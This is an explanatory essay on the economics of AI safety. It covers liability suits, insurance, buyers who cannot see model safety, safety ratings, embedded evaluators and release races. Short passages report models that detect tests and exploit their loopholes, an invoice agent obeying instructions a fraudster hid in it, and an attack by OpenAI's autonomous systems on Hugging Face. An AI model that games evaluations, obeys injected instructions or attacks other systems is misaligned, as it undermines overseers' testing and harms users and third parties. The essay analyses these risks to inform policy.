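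Other suits concern harm to people who were not using the product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI must pay. In the same month the law firm Edelson (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If such claims succeed, developers will have to take into account harm to people who could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer product.

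A Californian law has made some of these claims easier to bring. Since January 2026 it has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, that their product did not cause the harm.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software as well as physical goods. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but victims cannot claim under it for purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination alone.

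The best-documented large payment is a copyright settlement. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It made a first payment of $450 million in August 2026, according to a court status report cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The full settlement equals about 9% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*), or about eight days of revenue in the third quarter, when the total was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

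The settlement was a larger burden when Anthropic agreed to it. Semafor reported that the company had raised $32 billion in total by October 2025, and the settlement was nearly 5% of that. It shows that courts can impose a large cost on an AI developer when the victims are easy to identify and have a clear legal claim. It is weaker evidence about accidents, where victims may be hard to identify and lack a clear claim.

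### The case against heavy liability

Heavy liability can also keep useful products off the market. In the earlier model of release timing, full liability delayed some of them. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, describes a similar argument against expensive liability, that AI companies cannot afford it because they do not capture all the value they create.

Nottingham compares this with full liability combined with a subsidy, a version of the remedy described earlier. The advantage of that combination is that everyone can see the size of both payments. Weak liability is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it gives the most help to the products that do the most uncompensated harm.

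Compulsory insurance can also exclude useful firms. In the example above, a firm needs $33.0 million for safety and insurance before it has sold anything. A start-up whose product would eventually earn $60 million may not have the $33.0 million, and Shavell points out that future earnings cannot pay a premium due today. Investors could lend it the money, but only if they believed in the product.

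A shortage of insurance can have the same effect. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to strengthen the American market for AI insurance and so speed adoption. A hospital that could afford an AI system, for instance, might still refuse it if a single lawsuit could exhaust the hospital's reserves. Affordable insurance would encourage the hospital to buy the system, but would encourage careful use only if the insurer charged careful users less.

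### What a very large company still avoids paying

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, more than 250 times the loss in the spending example. It could therefore pay for an accident of that size, so the judgment-proof problem largely disappears under moderate assumptions. The problem could return if the company placed a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets and courts refused to make the parent pay. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and if it failed, victims could collect less than its cash on hand suggests because other creditors would have claims on the same money.

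A company's wealth does not help victims trace harm to it or give them a legal claim. Suppose victims traced half of a rich company's accidents and courts awarded compensation for half of the loss in each traced case. The company would then expect to pay a quarter of the loss, or $125 million per accident. With no other reason for caution, it would spend $9.2 million on safety, compared with $23.0 million if it expected to pay the full loss, and the chance of an accident would be 8% instead of 2%. Compulsory insurance would not change its choice, because the insurer would also expect to pay $125 million per accident.

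## Buyers who cannot see how safe a model is

When the customer bears the harm, a developer can have good reason to be careful even if no court ever makes it pay. Suppose a small business wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. Apart from any mistakes, the agent is worth $1,000 a year to the business. A serious mistake costs the business $10,000 and harms nobody else. A careful developer can supply an agent for $550 a year, including $150 for thorough testing, and the agent has a 1% chance a year of making a serious mistake. A careless developer skips the testing and can supply an agent for $400, but the chance of a serious mistake rises to 5%.

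A buyer who knows these figures expects to lose $100 a year with the careful agent and $500 with the careless one, so it will pay up to $900 for the first and $500 for the second. At those prices, the careful developer makes $350 per customer and the careless one makes $100. Testing raises profit by as much as it benefits society, so the developer's incentive to test is not distorted.

### When buyers know only the average

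Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that good products can disappear from a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. The main example was used cars. Buyers offer what an average car is worth, which is too little for owners of good cars to sell. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less, and owners of fairly good cars withdraw too. Economists call this adverse selection.

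The same thing can happen to the invoice agents if buyers cannot tell them apart. The table shows what buyers will pay for any agent, depending on how many agents they believe are careful.

| Share of careful agents | Price | Careful developer's profit | Careless developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $900 | $350 | $500 |
| Half | $700 | $150 | $300 |
| One in eight | $550 | $0 | $150 |
| None | $500 | −$50 | $100 |

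The careless developer always earns $150 more than the careful one, which is the cost of the testing it skipped. Developers that can change their methods will therefore stop testing. A developer that insists on testing will leave the market once fewer than one agent in eight is careful, because the price will no longer cover its costs. Eventually only careless agents will be for sale, at $500.

Developers bear this loss themselves, since each makes $100 per customer when it could have made $350. A careful developer wants buyers to know the truth, unlike a polluting factory, which would prefer that nobody found out. The market can also disappear. If careless agents had a 7% chance of a mistake, they would be worth $300, which is less than they cost to supply. Nobody would then sell any agents, even though careful ones would still be worth $350 more than they cost.

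Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers are wary. If they trusted every developer, they would pay $900 for careless agents and lose $400 a year more than they expected, and developers would not want to correct them. Buyers' ignorance does no harm if developers compensate customers in full for every mistake. Buyers would then pay $1,000 for either agent, and the careful developer would again make $350 and the careless one $100.

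### Why safety is hard to see

A single customer learns very little from its own experience about whether its agent is careful. If a careful agent has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a serious mistake and a careless one has a 95% chance, a buyer who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that its agent is careful at 51% after a year without trouble. A thousand customers who pooled their records would see about 10 mistakes from a careful agent and 50 from a careless one. But businesses rarely publicize such losses, and by the time a year's records exist, the developer may have replaced the model.

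Buyers also have difficulty judging safety by testing a model before purchase. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a buyer who tries it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Those tasks must also resemble the ones customers will set, which is hard to arrange for a general-purpose model. For example, an agent that handles ordinary invoices perfectly may still obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in one.

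More testing may not help if the model can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Thirty thousand clean results from such a model are weak evidence of how it will behave when it does not detect a test.

A product's safety also depends partly on factors outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and promotes itself as an evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point holds anyway. Customers cannot inspect a developer's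 procedures by using the product, just as the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model cannot see what a developer believes about the risk.

### When customers blame the whole industry

A developer can quickly demonstrate that its chatbot solves a problem that a rival's could not. It has no comparable way to show that its chatbot is less likely to leak a client's files, because almost any chatbot would get through a demonstration without a leak. A client whose files are leaked may therefore use less AI from every supplier. As a result, developers share part of their reputation for safety, while each keeps most of the credit for its own product's capability.

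Suppose an accident costs the firm in the earlier spending example $100 million in compensation. If customers blame AI in general, that firm and three other developers might each lose $20 million in profit from lost business. The firm counts only its own $120 million loss and spends $8.8 million on safety. The four firms together lose $180 million, so the firm would need to spend $12.8 million to maximise their combined profit.

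Now suppose customers know which firm to blame. That firm loses $80 million in profit, of which its three rivals gain $60 million. Its total loss is $180 million, so it spends $12.8 million on safety. The industry as a whole loses only $120 million, and joint profit would be highest if the firm spent $8.8 million. Clear blame raises spending above this joint-profit benchmark, while shared blame lowers it. If the harm to everyone is still $500 million, both amounts are far below the $23.0 million that is best for society.

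Customers can easily compare some safety features, such as refusals, by giving two models the same request. Developers therefore compete over refusals much as they compete over capability. This competition mainly discourages needless refusals, because customers notice when a filter blocks an innocent question but cannot see the frauds it prevents. Refusals also matter less as agents act for long periods without anyone asking them a question.

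Customers could name the brand after the Tylenol poisonings, so blame doesn't always spread to a whole industry. Recent events in AI fit the argument loosely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, drew public attention to the dangers of AI in general. Anthropic then promised to bring outside evaluators into its offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar promise. The companies may have been trying to protect a shared reputation, or they may have expected new regulation.

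### How a developer can prove that it is careful

To show buyers that its model is safer, a careful developer needs to do something that a careless one would not find worth copying. Announcing a commitment to safety does not work because a careless developer can do it just as easily.

A warranty can assure buyers that a developer has tested its model. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent promises to pay $5,000 towards each $10,000 mistake. Testing lowers the chance of a mistake by four percentage points, which saves the developer $200 in expected payments and costs $150, so the developer will test. A buyer who understands this will pay up to $950, and the developer makes $350 per customer, as much as if buyers could see everything. Any promised payment above $3,750 per mistake would make testing worthwhile. Under the $5,000 warranty, the buyer still bears half the loss, so it also has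 a reason to check what the agent pays.

A warranty is worthless if the developer cannot afford to honor it. The developer could also dispute every claim by arguing that the customer gave the agent bad instructions. And a warranty to the buyer does nothing for other people the product harms.

Published test results are persuasive only if the developer cannot choose which ones to publish. Suppose a careful model passes any given test 90% of the time and a careless one passes 50% of the time. If outsiders pick three tests in advance, the careful model has a 73% chance of passing all of them and the careless one has a 12.5% chance. If developers can instead run ten tests and publish their three best results, the careless model has a 95% chance of having three passes to show, so buyers learn almost nothing about which model is careful.

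Buyers could also draw conclusions from a developer's silence. If they assumed the worst about any developer that published nothing, the safest would publish to escape suspicion, then the next safest, until only the most dangerous stayed silent. Grossman (1981) made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The argument holds only if buyers notice the silence, publishing has little downside for the developer, and the developer cannot lie. In AI, disclosure often has a large downside because a detailed account of a safety test may also reveal how the developer built the model.

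### Visible and hidden safety work

Rewards for proof can distort the work. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If working on one task makes it harder to work on another, strongly rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on exam results, for example, may neglect their students' curiosity and writing. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward only what it can measure.

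Customers reward AI developers in a similar way. Suppose a developer has 20 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and two kinds of accident to prevent. A well-known public test measures the first risk, and outsiders cannot see the second. Each accident would cost society $500 million. The chance of each accident is 10% if nobody works on preventing it, and falls to 10% × exp(−n/5) if n researchers do.

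| | Ten researchers on each | Fifteen visible, five hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the visible kind of accident | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Chance of the hidden kind of accident | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Expected harm | $13.5 million | $20.9 million |

Splitting the researchers evenly between the visible and hidden risks is best for society. Customers may, however, reward good test results so much that the developer gains about seven times as much from reducing the visible risk as from an equal reduction in the hidden one. In that case, it will put 15 researchers on the visible risk and five on the hidden one. The test score improves, but expected harm rises by more than half. The fifteenth researcher on the visible risk prevents about $0.6 million of harm, less than the job costs, while a sixth on the hidden risk would prevent $3.3 million. The developer therefore spends too much on reducing the visible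 risk and too little on reducing the hidden one, and an outsider who sees only its total safety budget cannot detect either mistake.

This result depends on visible and hidden work competing for the same people. If the software a developer builds for public tests also helps it monitor its own systems, rewarding the visible work will also increase the hidden work.

### What the public ratings measure

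Two ratings are meant to give outsiders a clearer view. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their main models and the index team prepared reports on six others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

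Elon Musk's company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that neither company disclosed anything about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. Grossman's argument requires customers to assume the worst about companies that don't disclose, and the two companies' silence suggests that too few customers do. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

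In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest. On matters such as the resources used to build a model, these four companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. Professional buyers may ask harder questions than consumers do, but four companies are too few to confirm this.

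The transparency index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that candidly described a dangerous model could score well. The scores also go out of date quickly. The 2025 edition assessed models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which already have successors.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, tries to grade safety practices themselves. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts graded each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas, on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a B is worth 3.

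| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
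| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received their best grade for information sharing, the most visible of the six areas. We would expect this from Holmström and Milgrom's argument, but the reviewers may have graded this area more generously.

These grades are an imperfect guide for buyers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The overall grade includes a company's plans for preventing human extinction, which matter little to someone choosing an agent to process invoices. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Much of the evidence is public, so a careful company that publishes little may look the same as a reckless one.

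Companies could also raise their grades without becoming much safer. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that would improve each company's score "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, are mostly paperwork. Others, such as xAI building a substantial safety team, would take much more than modest effort and probably do more good.

A company can receive a poor rating without under-investing in safety, because the reviewers judged companies against absolute standards and did not compare the cost of better practices with the harm they would prevent. Ratings will also have little effect if customers never look at them. Los Angeles restaurants had to post their hygiene grades in the window, but AI companies do not have to display safety grades beside their chatbots.

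### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine work that customers and rating agencies never see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows this unpublished information to evaluators, who report their conclusions to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's.

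Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR evaluators publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

That power mattered within weeks. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),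 which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

Readers who cannot check the evidence themselves have to decide whether to trust the evaluator, and its record of criticising developers helps them do so. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Partly on the basis of its own tests, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator's approval is more credible when it also publishes objections like these. METR also took no payment for the November assessment,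 apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) published contract terms that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. The new terms give assessors more freedom, but the limits vary.

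Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

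*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes stricter limits. During the six-week pilot, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

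Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

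*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay can stop criminals from exploiting a flaw, but customers who buy the product in the meantime won't know about it.

Developers still choose their evaluators, and often pay them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors and never made payment depend on the results. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still soften its findings. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could reduce its revenue. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. A common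 fund that assigned evaluators to developers would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract.

Developers may neglect hidden safety work less if they do not know in advance what evaluators will examine. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly allows for this, because METR can set its own priorities within one large training run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work may make the models safer without telling customers much about them.

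A business that wants a model to pay its invoices will learn little from most of these assessments. OpenAI's assessments focus mainly on models during training and internal use, and METR's November reports on Anthropic are about the automation of research. The business would learn more from a developer's promise to refund misdirected payments.

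## Competition to release first

Most of the examples so far involve a single developer deciding when to release a model. A developer with rivals has another reason to hurry, because customers it wins while the others are still testing may stay with it. The extra market share a firm keeps by releasing before a rival is called a first-mover advantage, and it may lead a firm to skip testing it would have done without rivals.

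### Where a first-mover advantage could come from

Early users supply a developer with data. Their prompts and corrections reveal mistakes that staff did not foresee, especially on unusual requests, and fixing those mistakes attracts more users. Choi and colleagues also point to switching costs. Replacing an AI agent is awkward once it has learned how a client likes its invoices sorted. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a business may also have connected its other software to one model and written prompts and tests for it.

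AI may also speed up its own development. A developer with the best coding model can use it to build the next model faster and pull further ahead. The developer does not need to release the model to gain this advantage, because it can use the model internally while testing the version that customers will get. Self-improvement is therefore a strong reason to develop models quickly, but it is a reason to release them quickly only if the developer needs the revenue to pay for more research.

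User data may not protect a lead for long. Choi and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright that data helps less when rivals can collect similar data or when learning soon levels off. For example, a model already trained on thousands of corrected invoices probably improves very little with one more.

Consumers seem to move easily between chatbots. In a survey of 237 users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% had used at least two AI models in the previous six months. Two-thirds of respondents used ChatGPT, an early entrant that was still the most popular, but 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Google's Gemini came from ChatGPT. The respondents knew more about technology than most people, and trying a second chatbot costs far less than rebuilding a company's software.

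Evidence on how easily software developers switch between AI models is mixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives apps access to many models. New models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks, and apps commonly used several models at once. Yet between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* takes this as a sign of switching costs. But switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so customers may have been willing to pay more for better performance. The same paper reports that one start-up, Lindy, moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the much cheaper DeepSeek.

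Switching suppliers may become harder as businesses rely more on agents, even while prices fall. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), common standards for connecting models to other software make switching easier, but memories and data stored with the current supplier make it harder.

A lead is also worth less if it is short. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models developers that take turns releasing the best product. If a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the leading developers' combined annual revenue, a rival overtakes each new product within a month or two, and the lead changes about ten times a year. If a release costs 4% to 6%, each lead lasts five to six months. The firms behave differently from a cartel because each release takes customers from a rival. But this business stealing is smaller than the benefits to customers that the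 firms cannot charge for, so the model, which leaves out accidents, gives no reason to want slower releases.

### When two firms race

Choi and colleagues add a second firm to their model of release timing. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or test it and release it in the second. If both sell at the same time, they divide the market equally, and each earns half the profit if its product is safe or bears half the loss if it is not. If one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half, after its rival enters.

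The two products may have the same flaws, because developers use similar methods. If each is unsafe with probability λ and the correlation between the risks is ρ, the chance that both are safe is

m = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

The simplest case has a perfect test. Let E be what a firm expects to earn in one period by selling alone without testing:

E = (1 − λ) − λL

If E is positive, the firms lose nothing by releasing at once. If E is negative, they would maximise their combined profit by waiting for the test results, but either firm might release before then.

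Suppose the rival waits. A firm that jumps ahead has the first period to itself and gains E, which is negative. In the second period, its early release makes a difference only if both products are safe, in which case it has a share k instead of a half. If its own product is unsafe, it sells nothing in the second period whatever it did in the first. If only the rival's product is unsafe, the test keeps the rival out and the firm has the whole market either way. Jumping ahead therefore pays when

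E + δm(k − ½) > 0

where δ is the weight on the second period.

Now suppose the rival has released early. By joining it, the firm takes half of the first-period market and gains E/2. In the second period, if both products are safe, it has half the market instead of the 1 − k left for a latecomer, so it again gains k − ½. Joining pays when

E/2 + δm(k − ½) > 0

Choi and colleagues derive these conditions. When E is negative, a firm is more willing to release alongside a rival than before one, because the two firms then share the first-period loss.

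If each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the private loss L is 10, the correlation is 0.5 and both periods have equal weight, then E = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and m = 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. The table gives a firm's total expected payoff, in units of one period's profit.

| What the firm and its rival do | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| Firm releases early, rival waits | 0.544 | 0.458 |
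| Firm waits, rival releases early | 0.302 | 0.387 |
| Both release early | 0.423 | 0.423 |

If the early firm keeps 70% of the market, a firm gains 0.071 by releasing early when its rival waits and 0.121 by releasing early when its rival does too. Both firms therefore release early, and each earns 0.423 instead of the 0.473 it would have earned if both had waited, which is a race to the bottom by the joint-profit benchmark.

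If the early firm keeps 60%, a firm loses about 0.015 by releasing early while its rival waits, but gains about 0.036 by releasing early when its rival does too. Each firm will therefore do what it expects its rival to do. Both would prefer that they both wait, but a rumour that one is about to release could make them rush. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out. In the example, it can happen when the early firm keeps between about 56% and 62%. Above 62%, both firms always release early.

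How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose each period is a year, and the early firm has 70% of the market until its rival catches up, after which they share it equally. If catching up takes two months, the early firm's average share over the year is 53%, and both firms wait. A race becomes possible at about three and a half months and unavoidable beyond seven. Under these assumptions, the one-to-two-month gaps in the release model described earlier would not start a race, though gaps of five or six months might.

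Setting liability correctly for a single firm doesn't prevent the race. If D is 20 and customers' uncharged benefit C is 1, the formula for release timing gives L = 10, the level in this example. A single firm would then wait, which is best for society, but with k at 0.7 two firms release early. This leaves the firms worse off by a combined 0.1 and society by 0.2. Outsiders can lose far more than the firms do. If D were 50 and L still 10, the same race would leave society worse off by 3.2. Courts could stop the race by raising L above about 12.4, because neither firm would then release early even if its rival did.

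A race can also benefit society. If D is 20 but C is 3, society gains 1.6 when both firms release early, because customers value the product so highly that their loss from waiting a period for it would exceed the expected harm. Competition then corrects the excessive caution of firms that ignore their customers' gains. Choi and colleagues show that the race harms society only if D is large enough. With a perfect test and a 10% risk, D must be more than nine times 1 + C.

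They also find that similar designs make a race more likely, because when one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, and this makes an early start more valuable. The effect is small in the example, where moving from unrelated risks to identical ones lowers the share at which both firms always rush from 62.3% to 61.1%. It is larger at a 40% risk, with L reduced to keep E at −0.1, where the share falls from 77.8% to 66.7%.

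Choi and colleagues suggest weakening first-mover advantages through public support for models with openly published weights. This may work, but it conflicts with their assumption that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product. They also suggest giving academics more computing power and data to make designs more varied. They think direct rules such as the European Union's AI Act may be necessary where fear of missing out drives the race.

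The fear of missing out also depends on the assumption that a firm with half the customers causes half the harm. This is reasonable for an agent that mishandles invoices, but less so for a model that helps criminals write malicious software, since a gang needs access to only one such model. If each unsafe product caused the full loss however many customers it had, a firm that released early alongside a rival would get half the revenue but carry the full risk. At k = 0.7, one firm would then release early and the other would wait.

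### When firms wait for each other

Competition can also delay a release that would benefit both firms. If two firms build their products in the same way, each can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe, so each may wait for the other to release first.

Suppose there is a 12.5% chance that both products are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. The test catches only 80% of unsafe products, L is 10, the early firm keeps 60% of the market, and both periods count equally.

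| What the firm and its rival do | Firm's payoff | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.213 | 0.425 |
| Firm releases early, rival waits | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| Firm waits, rival releases early | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| Both release early | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The firms would earn more in total if at least one released early, because the market would reveal what an imperfect test might miss. But each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

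A larger first-mover advantage would help here. If the early firm kept more than about 67% of the market, one firm would be willing to release first, and above 71% both would release early. Policies that weaken first-mover advantages to prevent races can therefore discourage useful experiments when tests are poor.

Whether the experiment benefits society again depends on D. At D = 20 and C = 1, society gets 1.00 if either firm releases early and 0.85 if both wait. At D = 30, it loses 0.25 if either releases early and gets 0.40 if both wait. The firms' reluctance to release early would protect the public at D = 30, even though it lowers their combined profit.

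A firm can benefit from waiting even when the products have nothing in common. If a rival's product is more likely than not to be unsafe, a firm with little to gain from being first may wait for the rival to release, fail and leave the market. Choi and colleagues find that this can happen in a version of the model where L equals one period's profit and the chance of an unsafe product exceeds 50%. In that version, if the firms avoid races that both would prefer to avoid, races become possible first as the risk rises, then insufficient entry, and above about 73% neither is possible. Neither firm is tempted to release a very dangerous product early. Firms are most likely to race when a product is only slightly too risky to release untested.

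### Races with catastrophic stakes

Models in which firms trade speed against safety spending mostly concern much larger dangers, but parts of their reasoning also apply to ordinary accidents.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. The model assumes that this AI will transform the world, so each team has a reason to finish first, even if that means skimping on precautions. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

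A valuable prize for finishing first is enough to tempt firms to skimp on safety, even when the possible disaster would not destroy everyone. The prize is usually smaller in an ordinary market, because a company that comes second can still sell its product. The enmity also has a milder commercial equivalent, since a firm cares who wins when the winner takes its customers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift toward speed and a disaster becomes more likely. If there are enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to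 UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

A hypothetical contest, simpler than their model, distinguishes the two results. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety, and its chance of winning a $100 million prize is proportional to what it puts into speed. The chance that the winner's product causes an accident equals the share of its resources that it put into speed. An accident costs either the winner alone or every firm $100 million.

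| Number of firms | Accident chance if only the winner pays | Each firm's expected payoff | Accident chance if every firm pays | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | $33 million | 50% | $0 |
| 3 | 40% | $20 million | 67% | −$33 million |
| 4 | 43% | $14 million | 75% | −$50 million |

Adding firms makes an accident more likely whether only the winner pays for it or every firm does, so this result does not depend on catastrophic stakes. But firms will race at an expected loss only if a disaster would also hurt firms outside the race. If only the winner pays, a firm can always avoid a loss by dropping out. If every firm pays, three firms each expect to lose $33 million by racing, but a firm that dropped out while the other two raced would expect to lose $67 million.

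If one developer's accident drove customers away from all developers, this shared blame could produce a weak version of the same trap under moderate assumptions. But a firm that has left the AI business has no AI customers to lose. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan considers a similar puzzle about states, asking why the United States and China speed up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe.

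Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes disaster less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. The effect on disaster risk reverses at the same number of firms above which they race at a loss. If firms can drop out and avoid the harm, their number should never exceed that threshold. Under moderate assumptions, then, extra computing power might make racing firms safer, and restricting it might make them less safe.

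### How much of a race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the desire to win from each firm's failure to account for the danger it creates for its rivals. In the paper, three developers choose what share of their computing power to use to make models more capable. A developer that reaches highly advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three wipes out all three businesses.

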